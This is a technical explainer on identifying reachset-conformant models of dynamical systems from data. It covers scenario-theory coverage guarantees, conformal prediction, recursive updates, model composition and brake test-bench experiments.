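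Lützow and Althoff, who also left the linearization error out of the optimization, observed the effect in their tests. The identified sets matched the true ones for linear models, but for nonlinear models they became larger than the true sets at longer horizons, by an amount that depended on how nonlinear the model was.

### Why the cost uses separate test cases

Lützow and Althoff summed the cost over the identification test cases themselves. For a linear model, this choice doesn't affect the solution, because every test case has the same propagation matrices, so summing over more test cases only multiplies the cost by a constant.

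For a nonlinear model, each test case has its own Jacobians. In the earlier example of a neural network with outputs tanh(x) and 2 tanh(x) and an uncertain bias, a test case at x = 0 adds 3 to the weight of the bias, while one at x = 2 adds only 0.21. If the cost is computed from the identification data, removing the test case at x = 0 greatly reduces the weight of the bias relative to that of output errors. The solution can then change even if that test case's measurement lies well inside the reachable sets.

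The proof of the coverage guarantee assumes that a test case can change the solution only through its constraints, so the 2026 framework fixes the evaluation test cases and the random rotations in advance. An engineer can choose the evaluation test cases from the manoeuvres the safety check will later examine, so that the program keeps the sets small for those manoeuvres.

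## How much of the unseen behaviour is covered

The linear program ensures that the reachable sets contain every recording, but a safety check concerns runs that nobody has recorded yet. *Coverage* is the probability that all measured outputs of a new test case $\tilde m$ lie in the model's reachable sets, given the identification data $\mathcal{M}$:

$$\eta(\mathcal{M}) = \mathbb{P}\big\{\, y_k^{(\tilde m)}(S_T) \in \mathcal{Y}_k^{(\tilde m)}(S_M) \;\text{ for every step } k = 0, \dots, n_k - 1 \;\big|\; \mathcal{M} \,\big\}.$$

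A new test case is covered only if all of its outputs lie inside the reachable sets. Coverage can therefore be much lower than the share of individual outputs inside the sets, as it was for the research car EDGAR.

The definition also applies only up to the last recorded step. EDGAR's model came from six-step test cases, so a coverage guarantee for it would not extend to steps seven to ten.

Lützow and colleagues bound coverage with *scenario theory*, a branch of optimization that Calafiore and Campi introduced in 2005 for designing robust controllers. For d scaling factors and n test cases, the two bounds are

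$$\mathbb{E}\{\eta(\mathcal{M})\} \ge 1 - \frac{d}{n+1}, \qquad \mathbb{P}\{\eta(\mathcal{M}) \ge 1-\varepsilon\} \ge 1 - \sum_{i=0}^{d-1}\binom{n}{i}\,\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{n-i}.$$

The expectation and the probability are taken over random draws of the identification data. Neither bound depends on how the disturbances are distributed or on how accurate the nominal model is, though a poor nominal model makes the sets larger.

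### Why at most d test cases matter

The first bound follows from counting support test cases, the ones whose removal would change the identified scaling factors. If a new test case is not fully contained in the sets identified from the n recorded ones, the scaling factors identified from those n violate its constraints. Adding it to the linear program must then change the solution, so it is a support test case among the n + 1.

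At most d test cases would change the solution if removed. At the optimum of a linear program with d unknowns, constraints block every direction that would lower the objective, and d of them are always enough to do so. Removing a test case that contributes none of these d constraints leaves the solution unchanged. In the scalar example with two scaling factors, the deviations at steps 0 and 2 determined the solution, and the deviation at step 1 had no effect.

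If the test cases are exchangeable, the new one is as likely as any other to be a support test case. The probability that it is one is therefore at most d/(n + 1), which also bounds the probability that it escapes.

Conversely, if the new test case does not escape, the old scaling factors satisfy its constraints, so they remain optimal and the new test case is not a support test case. The expected probability of an escape therefore equals the average number of support test cases among n + 1 test cases, divided by n + 1. The bound is exact when there are always d support test cases and loose when there are usually fewer.

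### Why the auxiliary variables do not count

The linear program has many unknowns besides the scaling factors. For the pendulum with ten steps, the reachset program adds 185 auxiliary variables per test case, or 92,500 for 500 test cases. If these variables counted towards d, the bound would be far below zero.

They don't count because each auxiliary variable appears only in the constraints of its own test case. For test case m, the program asks whether some explanation of the measurements exists under the scaling factors α. The answer depends only on α, so the test case defines a set of acceptable scaling factors,

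$$\mathcal{A}^{(m)} = \{\, \alpha \ge 0 \;\mid\; \text{some } \beta^{(m)} \text{ satisfies the constraints of test case } m \,\}.$$

This set is a convex polyhedron in d dimensions. Minimizing γα over the intersection of these polyhedra gives the same scaling factors as the original program. Lützow and colleagues need the polyhedra only for the proof, since constructing them would take a lot of computation. For reachset conformance, the same result follows directly from the halfspace form because it has no auxiliary variables.

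Any other unknown that all test cases share counts toward d. A program that also solves for the centers of the uncertainty sets gets a better fit, but its larger d lowers the guaranteed coverage.

### Adding a confidence level

The first bound applies to coverage averaged over all the data sets an engineer might have recorded. With d = 2 and n = 99, this average is at least 1 − 2/100 = 0.98, but the one data set the engineer has could still give a model with much lower coverage. The second bound limits how likely this is.

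It is easiest to see with one scaling factor, where the program returns the largest of the minimum values of α that the n test cases require. Call a test case demanding if its minimum is in the top 5% of all possible test cases. Coverage can fall below 0.95 only if none of the n recordings is demanding, which has probability $0.95^n$, or 0.6% for n = 99. With d scaling factors, the sum in the second bound is the probability that fewer than d of the n recordings are in such a 5% group. For d = 2, n = 99 and ε = 0.05, this is

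$$0.95^{99} + 99 \cdot 0.05 \cdot 0.95^{98} \approx 0.006 + 0.032 = 0.039,$$

so coverage is at least 0.95 with a confidence of about 0.96.

Under somewhat stricter conditions, mainly that there are always exactly d support test cases, the coverage follows a Beta distribution with parameters n − d + 1 and d (Lützow, Garatti and colleagues, *Multi-Variable Conformal Prediction*, 2026). For the same example, its mean is 0.98 and its standard deviation is 0.014.

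The pendulum has five scaling factors, and its expected coverage with 500 test cases is at least 0.99. Lützow and colleagues calculate that coverage is at least 0.95 with a confidence above $1 - 10^{-6}$, and that raising the coverage level to 0.98 at the same confidence takes about 1,160 test cases. Raising the confidence takes fewer additional test cases. For coverage of 0.95, about 230 test cases give a confidence of 0.99, and doubling that number gives $1 - 10^{-6}$.

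The same calculation for other models, with the last two columns rounded to the nearest ten, gives the following numbers of test cases:

| Scaling factors d | Expected coverage 0.95 | Coverage 0.95 with confidence 0.99 | Coverage 0.99 with confidence 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39 | 130 | 660 |
| 5 | 99 | 230 | 1,160 |
| 16 | 319 | 530 | 2,670 |
| 50 | 999 | 1,350 | 6,780 |

The number of test cases needed grows roughly in proportion to d, so models with many uncertain parameters need many test cases. With a separate generator for every input, the industrial robot would have needed at least 24 scaling factors, and 200 test cases would have guaranteed an expected coverage of at most 0.88. For reachset and trace conformance, Lützow and colleagues let all twelve disturbances share one generator and left out uncertainty in the six motor torques. This reduced d to 7 and raised the guaranteed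 expected coverage to 0.965.

Both bounds are informative only if there are more test cases than scaling factors. For the brake system, Lützow, Urbano and colleagues fitted six scaling factors to six test cases, which guarantees an expected coverage of only 1 − 6/7, or 14%. Their neural-network model of the hydraulic unit has 18 scaling factors and eight test cases, so the bound is negative. They use the brake data to demonstrate the workflow and state that useful guarantees would need considerably more test cases.

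### The pendulum experiment

Lützow and colleagues checked both bounds on the simulated pendulum, where they could generate as many new test cases as they liked. They drew 200 random data sets for each of four sizes (50, 100, 150 and 200 test cases). From each data set, they identified one model for each of the three conformance relations, for a total of 2,400 models. They then estimated the coverage of each model's linearized sets from 1,000 new test cases.

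The mean coverage exceeded the first bound for every relation and every data-set size. At the chosen confidence of 0.99, the second bound guarantees a coverage of about 0.785 with 50 test cases and 0.94 with 200 for reachset and trace conformance. Up to 1% of the 2,400 models, or 24, may fall below the guaranteed level, but only five did.

The bound is loose because it allows for five support test cases, while reachset and trace conformance had only 2.2 to 2.7 on average. By the identity above, the expected coverage with 200 test cases is then about 0.99, compared with 0.975 from the bound. The guarantee therefore allows for about twice as many escapes as actually occur.

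Part of the reason is that the linear program sets some scaling factors to zero, such as the one for the initial angular velocity. The constraint α ≥ 0 determines these factors without a test case.

For simulation conformance, the average was 2.8 to 2.9 out of a possible three, so the bound is nearly exact. The measured states separate the three sources of error: a deviation in the next angle comes only from the kick, one in the next velocity only from the torque, and one in the output only from the noise. So the largest deviation of each kind determines the corresponding scaling factor.

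These results concern the linearized sets, but the bounds also hold for the nonlinear model with error compensation, because that model can reach everything in those sets. The quadrotor has 16 scaling factors for reachset conformance, so the 100 test cases in the compensation experiment guarantee an expected coverage of 0.84. The compensated models reproduced about 95% of new test cases.

### Counting the support test cases afterwards

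When an engineer finds only two support test cases, the *wait-and-judge* approach can give a better guarantee than the one for d = 5. The engineer solves the program, counts the support test cases, and then calculates the coverage level with a formula that accounts for choosing the number after seeing the data. Substituting the count for d in the second bound would be wrong, because that bound assumes a number fixed beforehand.

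Lützow, Garatti and colleagues use a formula of this type. For a single program whose solution satisfies all its constraints, with s support test cases and a confidence of 1 − δ, the guaranteed coverage is 1 − ε, where ε solves

$$\frac{\delta}{n}\sum_{j=s}^{n-1}\frac{\binom{j}{s}}{\binom{n}{s}}\,\frac{1}{(1-\varepsilon)^{\,n-j}} = 1.$$

For the pendulum, the gain is negligible. With 200 test cases and a confidence of 0.99, the bound fixed in advance guarantees a coverage of 0.943. Finding two support test cases raises this guarantee to 0.946, while finding three lowers it to 0.936. The engineer cannot calculate both bounds and report the better one at the same confidence, because that would be another choice made after seeing the data.

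Wait-and-judge helps when d is large and most of the generators turn out to be unnecessary. In the neural-network model of the hydraulic unit, only two of the 18 scaling factors were nonzero, so at most two test cases should have determined the solution. If an engineer identified such a model from 200 test cases, the bound for d = 18 would guarantee a coverage of 0.86 at a confidence of 0.99, and wait-and-judge would guarantee 0.95. A template with only those two generators, chosen in advance, would have guaranteed 0.97.

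### Conformal prediction with several variables

Conformal prediction, a statistical method, gives the same kind of guarantee. Its most common form, split conformal prediction, assigns each calibration case a score, such as the size of the prediction error, and computes a threshold from these scores. The prediction set for a new case contains every output whose score is at most the threshold. If the threshold is the largest of n scores, a new case's score exceeds it with probability at most 1/(n + 1).

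Lützow, Garatti and colleagues show that choosing the threshold is a scenario program with one variable, which finds the smallest threshold that is at least as large as every score. Their *multi-variable conformal prediction* allows any number of variables, so the same data can determine both the shape and the size of the sets. They list reachset-conformant identification as a special case, with the scaling factors as variables. The usual alternative is to fit the shape on one part of the data and the size on the rest. A later section compares the two approaches in experiments.

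Split conformal prediction can also ignore some of the largest scores to make the sets smaller, which suggests a way to handle outliers in reachset-conformant identification. Multi-variable conformal prediction replaces the engineer's free choice of which recordings to remove with a fixed procedure. In each round, the procedure removes all current support test cases, plus enough others to make exactly d according to a rule fixed in advance, and solves the program again. After ρ rounds,

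$$\mathbb{E}\{\eta(\mathcal{M})\} \ge 1 - \frac{d\,(\rho+1)}{n+1}.$$

With five scaling factors and 499 test cases, the expected coverage is at least 0.99 if no test cases are removed. Removing 20 test cases over four rounds lowers this bound to 0.95. The bound still applies to coverage of all future test cases, including ones like those removed.

Lützow, Garatti and colleagues calibrate several outputs jointly and prove that the resulting boxes never extend beyond those from separate thresholds for each output with the same expected coverage. Separate thresholds require dividing the allowed miss rate among the outputs to keep their combined misses within the limit, so a test case that is extreme in two outputs counts twice against that rate. In the joint procedure it counts once, so another test case can be removed as well.

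One experiment used ellipses to predict the position of a car at an intersection, with both the shape and the size of the ellipses computed from the same 2,000 calibration points. The target was coverage of at least 0.95 with confidence $1 - 10^{-6}$. In 500 repetitions, coverage never fell below 0.954 and averaged about 0.97. The average has to be well above 0.95 if at most one data set in a million may give coverage below that level.

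A second variant penalizes violations instead of forbidding them and doesn't require the problem to be convex. The wait-and-judge formula comes from this variant, where s also includes the violated test cases. The variant could be useful for gray-box identification, which becomes nonconvex when unknown constants and scaling factors are fitted together.

### Exchangeable and independent test cases

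All of these guarantees assume that the new test case comes from the same source as the recorded ones. The expected coverage guarantee holds if the test cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Lützow, Urbano and colleagues prove this for dynamical systems by stacking all outputs of a run into one vector, so that a whole trajectory counts as a single data point and its steps may depend on one another in any way. The confidence bound requires the stronger assumption that the test cases are independent draws from one distribution.

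Suppose a factory has 100 carts, one of which has a worn wheel. An engineer tests 99 of them in random order, identifies a single bound on the slip, and uses it for the last cart. The worn cart is left untested with probability 1/100. Its slip is then certain to exceed the bound, and coverage is zero. The expected coverage is therefore 0.99, as the first bound requires. The second bound would put the probability of coverage below one half at $0.5^{99}$, but it is actually 1%. The carts are exchangeable but not independent, because finding the worn one shows that all the others are sound.

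### Windows cut from one recording

Cutting a long recording into overlapping windows gives more test cases, but they are far from independent. A run of 1,000 steps contains 991 windows of ten steps, and neighbouring windows share nine of their ten outputs. Even the 100 windows that don't overlap may not be independent, because a worn wheel or a hot brake affects all of them.

Suppose one cart in twenty has a worn wheel, and a model encloses the runs of worn carts only if the data include one. An engineer records ten carts, cuts 100 windows from each, and identifies one scaling factor. Treating the windows as 1,000 separate test cases gives an expected coverage of 0.999. But with probability $0.95^{10}$, or 60%, none of the ten carts is worn, and every run of a worn cart then falls outside the reachable set. This alone leaves 3% of new runs uncovered on average, 30 times as many as the engineer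 calculated. Counting each cart as one test case gives 1 − 1/11, or 0.91, which is a valid bound for a new cart.

For the industrial robot data, Lützow and colleagues cut each test case from a random run of one of 34 recorded trajectories, starting at a random time. If we treat the recordings as fixed, these test cases are independent draws, even when two of them overlap. The guarantee then applies to further test cases cut from the same recordings, but not to a trajectory that the robot has never performed.

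For a new trajectory, the safe choice is to count each of the 34 trajectories as one test case and require the model to enclose every window in that trajectory. With seven scaling factors, the expected coverage is then at least 1 − 7/35, or 0.80, provided the new trajectory is exchangeable with the others. The guarantee is stronger despite the lower number, because it covers every window of the new trajectory at once. Lützow and colleagues already count this way for simulation conformance, checking each transition separately but treating all transitions from one run as a single test case.

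### Changed operating conditions

Even independent test cases support a guarantee only for the conditions under which they were run. All eight brake test cases used a reference pressure of 54 bar and an initial speed of 100 km/h, so they provide no evidence about gentle braking, however often the engineers repeat them.

The test conditions were also chosen deliberately. One of the eight tests used a corroded disk, but the share of corroded disks in traffic may differ. Lützow and colleagues note that designed test cases still give valid bounds, but only for the distribution that the design procedure produces. An engineer who wants a guarantee for daily use has to sample test cases from daily use.

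If only part of the operation changes, the loss of coverage is easy to bound. Suppose coverage is 0.99 under the original conditions, and 10% of later runs are of a kind that the tests never included. If all of those runs leave the reachable set, coverage falls to 0.9 × 0.99, or about 0.89. A new controller can change nearly every run, which may make this bound too low to be useful (see the section on learned controllers).

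### Data used twice

Fitting the nominal model and the uncertainty to the same recordings also breaks the guarantee. In the extreme case, a large neural network memorizes eight recordings exactly. Its errors on them are zero, so the linear program sets every scaling factor to zero and the reachable sets shrink to single points. Almost every new test case then falls outside these sets.

The proof fails because the number of support test cases is no longer limited to d. In a least-squares fit, every test case affects the parameters, so removing any one changes the nominal model and usually the scaling factors. Both nominal models of the brake system have this problem, because Lützow, Urbano and colleagues fitted the structural model and trained the neural network on the same test cases that they then used to identify the uncertainty. Their general procedure avoids the problem by taking the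 nominal model from physics or from an additional data set. For the robot, Lützow and colleagues identified the friction terms from two trajectories that they didn't use again.

The cost function must not depend on the identification data either, for the reason given in the previous section. The optimum must also be unique, because otherwise removing a test case that constrains nothing could make the solver return a different optimum.

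A last condition, *non-degeneracy*, requires that solving the program with only the support test cases gives the same solution as using all test cases. A duplicated decisive recording violates this condition. Removing either copy changes nothing, so neither is a support test case, even though the solution depends on them. Sensors that round coarsely or reach the end of their range can produce similar ties. Lützow and colleagues consider the condition mild. The counting argument for the expected coverage doesn't use it, but wait-and-judge would be misleading if the count of support test cases left out recordings that matter.

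### Coverage for one particular test case

A safety check examines one plan, but coverage is *marginal*, meaning that it is averaged over all plans that might come up. A model can have a marginal coverage of 0.99 and still miss many runs of a rare manoeuvre.

Suppose 25 of the 500 pendulum test cases are large swings and the new test case is one too, so it is exchangeable with those 25. As before, it can escape only if it is a support test case, and at most five of the 26 large swings can be support test cases. The expected coverage for large swings is therefore at least 1 − 5/26, or 0.81. This is consistent with 0.99 overall, because a 19% miss rate on 5% of the test cases adds only about one percentage point to the overall miss rate.

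A plan that nobody has run has no comparable recordings, so its bound is 1 − 5/1, which is negative and guarantees nothing, although the model may well enclose the plan's outputs. If the engineer runs that plan 99 times and includes the recordings, the expected coverage for another run of it is at least 0.95, whatever the other recordings contain. The same applies to a group of behaviours, such as large swings. Recording large swings more often than they occur in normal use improves their guarantee, but the marginal guarantee then refers to the altered mix of behaviours.

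## Updating models and combining them

Each new recording can raise the guaranteed coverage, but it also enlarges the linear program, which the engineer then has to solve again in full. *Recursive identification* avoids this by keeping only the scaling factors from the earlier data and updating them to fit the new recordings. It can also phase out old recordings when the system has changed.

### Fitting new recordings on top of an old model

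Let $\mathcal{W}$ be the old uncertainty set and $\mathcal{M}'$ the new test cases. In the most efficient method that Lützow, Urbano and colleagues describe, the new set $\mathcal{W}'$ must explain every measurement in $\mathcal{M}'$ and contain the old set, shrunk by a *forgetting factor* λ between 0 and 1:

$$\mathcal{W}' \supseteq \lambda\,\mathcal{W}.$$

If both sets are centered at zero and use the same generator template, it is enough to require α′ ≥ λα. The update is then the usual linear program on the new test cases, with this constraint in place of α′ ≥ 0. These few inequalities replace the entire old data set, and the nominal model stays the same.

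With λ = 1, no scaling factor can shrink. The new reachable sets contain the old ones, so they enclose both the old and the new recordings, but they can be larger than necessary. In the scalar example, the recordings gave a noise bound of 0.1 and a disturbance bound of 0.2. Suppose a new run deviates by 0.3 at all three steps. The deviation at step 0 raises the noise bound to 0.3. Solving the program on all the data would then lower the disturbance bound to 0.07, because the larger noise bound also accounts for most of the old deviations. The recursive update keeps the disturbance bound at 0.2, so the half-widths are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6 instead of 0.3, 0.37 and 0.4.

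Lützow, Urbano and colleagues write that coverage then increases according to the bound for the growing data set. This is right with one scaling factor, because the largest α that any test case requires is the same whether the data are processed all at once or in two batches. With several scaling factors, the recursive update can return different factors from a single program solved on all the data. The counting argument from the previous section is about that single program, so it doesn't carry over directly.

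Two weaker bounds are valid. The updated sets contain the old ones, so coverage cannot fall, and the bound 1 − d/(n + 1) from the n old test cases still holds. The update is itself a linear program with d unknowns and n′ new test cases, so 1 − d/(n′ + 1) also holds. With d = 5 scaling factors, n = 499 old test cases and n′ = 100 new ones, the bounds are 0.99 and 0.95. Pooling the data would give 0.992, only slightly higher than the first bound.

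With λ between 0 and 1, the sets still enclose all the new recordings but may shrink wherever they are larger than necessary to enclose them. They shrink slowly if λ is close to 1. A bound that isn't necessary to enclose any new recording takes 69 updates to halve with λ = 0.99 and seven with λ = 0.9.

The old coverage bound no longer applies, even for λ = 0.99. Suppose one cart in five has a worn wheel that slips by exactly 0.1 m at every step, and the others slip by at most 0.05 m. If the next batch contains no worn cart, the update lowers the slip bound from 0.1 m to 0.099 m. Every run of a worn cart then leaves the reachable set, and coverage drops to 0.8. Only the bound from the new data still applies, provided the engineer chooses λ without looking at those data.

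With λ = 0, the update discards the old data and becomes a fresh identification on $\mathcal{M}'$. Every λ below 1 gives the same guarantee, 1 − d/(n′ + 1). A larger λ only keeps the sets wide enough for old behaviour that hasn't yet appeared in the new recordings. Lützow, Urbano and colleagues therefore describe λ as a measure of how much the engineer trusts the old data to represent the current system.

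### Replacing old constraints with fewer, stricter ones

The forgetting factor comes from Lützow and Althoff's *Recursive Identification of Reachset-Conformant Models using Constraint Underapproximation* (American Control Conference, 2025). They wanted to fix two weaknesses of solving one program on all the data. The program becomes large, and the result is too conservative for a system that changes over time, because the sets have to enclose all of its past behavior.

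The main new algorithm reduces the number of constraints. The old recordings define a region of acceptable scaling factors, which may have thousands of faces. The algorithm replaces this region with a simpler one inside it. Any scaling factors chosen from the smaller region satisfy all the old constraints, so the model still encloses the old recordings. But the smaller region may exclude the best choice, which makes the reachable sets larger.

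The requirement α′ ≥ α is an extreme case of this. In the scalar example, the acceptable region includes the pair with a noise bound of 0.3 and a disturbance bound of 0.07, but the simpler region contains only pairs with a noise bound of at least 0.1 and a disturbance bound of at least 0.2. A less drastic simplification would drop only the constraint from step 1. This would leave the acceptable region unchanged, because the constraints from steps 0 and 2 imply the one from step 1.

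In numerical experiments, Lützow and Althoff found that their recursive methods were significantly more efficient and only slightly more conservative than solving one optimization problem on all the data. In *Online Data-Driven Reachability Analysis using Zonotopic Recursive Least Squares*, Naderi Akhormeh, Hegazy and Alanwar (2025) also give older data less weight, but they compute reachable sets directly from state measurements and assume known noise bounds.

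### When the system changes before anyone can test it

An engineer may have to assess a design change before the new part exists. Lützow, Urbano and colleagues suggest enlarging the old uncertainty set by a margin, $\mathcal{W}' = \mathcal{W} \oplus \Delta\mathcal{W}$, and repeating the safety check. The margin comes from engineering judgment or from experience with similar changes.

Suppose the cart gets wheels from another supplier, and the engineer raises the slip bound from 0.1 m to 0.15 m. After eight commands, the reachable set ends at 9.2 m instead of 8.8 m, still short of the wall at 9.5 m. Running this calculation backwards can be more useful. The plan passes for any slip below 0.1875 m, so the engineer only has to judge whether the new wheels could slip that far, almost twice the old bound.

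The result has no statistical guarantee, because recordings from the old wheels are not exchangeable with runs on the new ones. The old recordings would be the same even if the new wheels slipped by 0.3 m. Lützow, Urbano and colleagues therefore call this a rapid, conservative assessment, to be followed by a new calibration once there are enough measurements of the changed system.

### Connecting conformant models

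A change to one part shouldn't force an engineer to model the whole product again. It needn't if the model of the product consists of separate models of its parts, and if conformance of the parts implies conformance of the whole. Lützow, Urbano and colleagues prove that it does for three kinds of connection:

- Serial: the output of one part is the input of the next.
- Parallel: several parts receive the same input, and a known rule combines their outputs.
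- Feedback: the input of a part depends on its own earlier outputs.

Applying these three repeatedly covers any block diagram built from them. The connections can also be uncertain, for example when a cable distorts the signal, as long as the model uses a set that contains every possible distortion.

The proof for the serial case takes two steps. Let $\mathcal{U}$ be the set of signals that the first real part can send to the second, and $\mathcal{U}'$ the set that its model can send. Since the first model is conformant, $\mathcal{U} \subseteq \mathcal{U}'$. For the second part,

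$$\mathcal{Y}_k(S_{T,2},\, \mathcal{U}) \;\subseteq\; \mathcal{Y}_k(S_{M,2},\, \mathcal{U}) \;\subseteq\; \mathcal{Y}_k(S_{M,2},\, \mathcal{U}').$$

The first inclusion holds because the second model is conformant for every input. The second inclusion holds because allowing more inputs can only add outputs. Repeating the argument for each part extends it to longer chains.

For feedback, the proof instead uses induction over time steps. At step 0, the real loop and the model receive the same outside input, so the model's outputs contain the real ones. These outputs determine the model's inputs at step 1, which therefore contain the real inputs, and the same reasoning applies at each later step. This works only if the feedback is *strictly causal*, meaning that the input at step k depends on outputs only up to step k − 1. If it also depended on the output at step k, the proof would be circular,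 because showing containment of the inputs would require containment of the outputs, and vice versa.

Merging the equations of two models can miss outputs of the real system. The proof avoids this by letting $\mathcal{U}'$ contain every sequence that takes one value from the reachable set at each step, including sequences that the first model cannot produce. In the pendulum example from the first section, the target system jumped from a to −a, while the model could only stay at a or at −a. Suppose a second part outputs the change in its input since the previous step. The real output is then −2a, but a model that inserts the pendulum's equations into those of the second part predicts 0. Passing on every combination of reachable values gives −2a, 0 and 2a, which includes the real output. Merging the equations is safe if the first model is trace conformant, or if the output of the second part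 depends only on its current input.

Passing on every combination can make the reachable set too large, especially in feedback loops. Suppose a cart starts within 1 m of its target, and a controller moves it back at each step by half its last measured distance. The real distance halves at each step. But when the model passes on only sets, a cart at 1 m can receive the command meant for a cart at −1 m. The half-width of the reachable set therefore grows to 1.5 m, then 2.25 m, and reaches 58 m after ten steps. The model is still conformant, but a set this large is useless. A trace-conformant model of the cart, merged with the controller's equations, would work much better.

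### How the coverage guarantees add up

Identified models are conformant only with some probability, so Lützow, Urbano and colleagues also derive a coverage bound for the connected model. A new run of the whole system can leave the connected model's reachable sets only if at least one part leaves its own. The probability of a miss is therefore at most the sum of the parts' miss probabilities, whether or not the parts tend to fail together. If part i has $d_i$ scaling factors and each part has n test cases, this gives

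$$\mathbb{E}\{\eta(\mathcal{M})\} \;\ge\; 1 - \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{d_i}{n+1}.$$

If a system has two parts, each with five scaling factors and 499 test cases, the expected coverage is at least 0.99 for each part and at least 0.98 for both together. A single model of the whole system with the same ten factors and 499 test cases would have the same 0.98 bound.

For a system with four parts that each come in three variants, the engineer identifies 12 models instead of analysing 81 complete configurations.

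However, the bound requires the recordings of each part to be exchangeable with what that part experiences during a new run of the whole system. A team that tests a brake disk with smooth, slowly rising pressures hasn't met this condition if the real hydraulic unit produces sudden jumps. Lützow, Urbano and colleagues propose test cases whose signals match at the interfaces, so that the recorded output of one part is the recorded input of the next. For example, the disk team could replay pressures recorded from the hydraulic unit, but then it has to wait for those recordings.

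The closure theorem has no such condition. It assumes that the models are conformant for every input, so different teams can work with unrelated data at different times. The coverage bound makes much weaker assumptions about the models but stronger ones about the data. Under this bound, a change to one part can also affect the guarantee for another. For example, if a software update makes the hydraulic unit respond faster, the unchanged disk receives pressures that its old recordings don't represent.

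Connecting separately identified models usually gives wider reachable sets than identifying one model of the whole system. The errors allowed in each part must be large enough to account for that part's own measurements, and the connected model allows the worst case of every part at the same time. Joint identification can instead use the smallest combination of errors that accounts for the final output.

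### The brake test bench

Lützow, Urbano and colleagues tested these methods on a car's front brake. A hydraulic unit receives a reference pressure and, after a dead time of 0.14 s, builds up pressure in the caliper, which presses the pads against the disk. The braking torque is the product of the caliper pressure, the piston area, the friction radius and the friction coefficient. The test bench measures pressure and torque every 0.015 s.

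Each test case began with a run-in of 20 brake applications at moderate pressure, which gave the disk a defined surface condition. The bench then braked once from 100 km/h at a reference pressure of 54 bar and recorded 100 time steps, or 1.5 s. The eight test cases differed in temperature and surface condition. The last column gives the gain that best fits each recording in a deterministic model, where a higher gain means the pressure builds up faster.

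| Test case | Run-in | Disk at the start of the recording | Fitted gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | dry, below 200 °C | dry, 25–50 °C | 2.34 |
| T2 | dry, below 400 °C | dry, 25–50 °C | 2.39 |
| T3 | dry, below 400 °C | dry, 50–100 °C | 2.33 |
| T4 | dry, above 200 °C | dry, 0–25 °C | 4.05 |
| T5 | dry, above 400 °C | dry, 25–50 °C | 2.22 |
| T6 | wet, below 200 °C | dry, 50–100 °C | 2.33 |
| T7 | dry, below 200 °C | wet, 0–25 °C | 2.24 |
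| T8 | dry and corroded, below 200 °C | dry, at least 100 °C | 3.23 |

No single deterministic model fits all of them well. When Lützow, Urbano and colleagues fitted one to T3–T8 together, its mean squared pressure error was about 8 to 17 times that of the individual fits. Engineers who rely on deterministic models would need one for each combination of conditions, and even the coarse division in the table gives 96 combinations.

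### One model for all conditions

The reachset-conformant model used the jointly fitted equations with six uncertain quantities, and the linear program calibrated the bounds on these quantities using T3–T8. Three of the bounds were zero. The others were 1.30 for the gain, 0.63 for the pressure reading and 0.27 for the torque reading. The resulting sets enclosed all six recordings, as the calibration requires, and also T1 and T2, which were not used in the calibration.

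This is encouraging but weak evidence. A model that covers only half of all runs would enclose two random ones a quarter of the time. T1 and T2 were also not random, because Lützow, Urbano and colleagues had chosen the other six so that together they contain every individual condition. The gains of T1 and T2 lie well inside the range of the other six. Holding out T4, with its cold disk, or T8, with its corroded disk, would have been a harder test.

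All the bounds on friction are zero, although the study names friction as a primary source of uncertainty. The program attributed the variation in torque to error in the torque reading because this gave a lower objective value. At 54 bar, both explanations fit. But an error in the friction coefficient changes the torque in proportion to the pressure, so its effect would double at twice the pressure, while the model would still allow only 0.27 once the pressure has settled. The recordings can't show whether this would happen because they all used the same reference pressure.

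Lützow, Urbano and colleagues propose replacing the fixed delay and piston area with sets of possible values so that one model can cover different hydraulic units and calipers. They did not test this on hardware, and all the recordings come from the same disk and pad.

### A software change

Next, they doubled the proportional gain of the pressure controller and recorded one new test case, T9. The pressure now rose faster, and the old model no longer fully enclosed the recording between 0.2 s and 0.4 s. They updated the model recursively from T9 alone. They chose λ = 0.99 because one recording was too little to justify forgetting much of the earlier data, and because they didn't expect the change to reduce the uncertainty much.

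The bound on the gain rose from 1.30 to 1.71 and the bound on the torque reading from 0.27 to 0.73. The new sets enclose T9 by construction. Because the uncertainty sets are symmetric around zero, the model now also allows pressure to build up more slowly than before, even though the controller became faster. An engineer who knows what changed might get smaller sets by also adjusting the nominal gain.

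### A neural network for the hydraulic unit

For the third experiment, Lützow, Urbano and colleagues treated the hydraulic unit as a black box, such as a supplier might deliver. A neural network with 16 hidden neurons and tanh activation predicted the next caliper pressure from the last ten reference and caliper pressures. They made the biases of the hidden neurons uncertain, as in zono-conformal prediction, and added one uncertain term to the predicted pressure and one to the pressure reading. Of these 18 uncertain quantities, only one bias (1.74) and the term added to the pressure reading (0.34) received nonzero bounds.

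The sets enclosed all eight pressure recordings but were wider than those of the physical model. The network has 353 weights and biases, and the eight recordings provide only about 720 predictions to train it on.

A bound of 1.74 on a bias is also large for a linearized model. If the neuron's input is near zero on the reference trajectory, its linearized output can change by up to 1.74, while the real tanh output changes by at most 0.94. Unlike ConfID's model, this one has no additive terms to compensate for the difference, so the enclosure holds for the linearized sets but not necessarily for the network itself.

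### The connected brake model

The last experiment connected this network to a separate friction model, which predicts torque from measured caliper pressure and has three scaling factors. The connected model predicts torque directly from the reference pressure and the first few measurements. Merging the equations is safe here because the predicted torque depends only on the current pressure.

The connected model's sets enclosed the torque recordings without further identification. They were wider than those of the friction model alone, which receives the real pressure as input, and wider than those of the physical model, whose pressure and friction errors the program had calibrated together.

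The experiment shows that the construction works when both models come from the same runs of the assembled brake, so that the signals at the interface match automatically. It did not cover parts tested separately, where different teams would find it hard to make those signals match.

### What the brake data guarantee

The coverage bounds for the five models follow from the number of scaling factors and test cases. A negative bound gives no information.

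| Model | Scaling factors | Test cases | Bound on expected coverage | Test cases needed for 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical model | 6 | 6 | 0.14 | 119 |
| Physical model after the software change | 6 | 1 | negative | 119 |
| Neural network | 18 | 8 | negative | 359 |
| Friction model | 3 | 8 | 0.67 | 59 |
| Connected model | 21 | 8 | negative | 419 |

Lützow, Urbano and colleagues used the same recordings to fit each nominal model and to calibrate its uncertainty, so strictly speaking even the two positive bounds don't hold. They used all eight recordings for both the network and the friction model, which left none to test those two models or the connected model.

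Based on the table, a useful guarantee for the connected model would require several hundred brake applications, plus a separate set of recordings to train the network. Lützow, Urbano and colleagues also call for considerably more test cases, covering a broader range of operating conditions and, above all, varying input signals.

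## Other ways to obtain reachable sets from data

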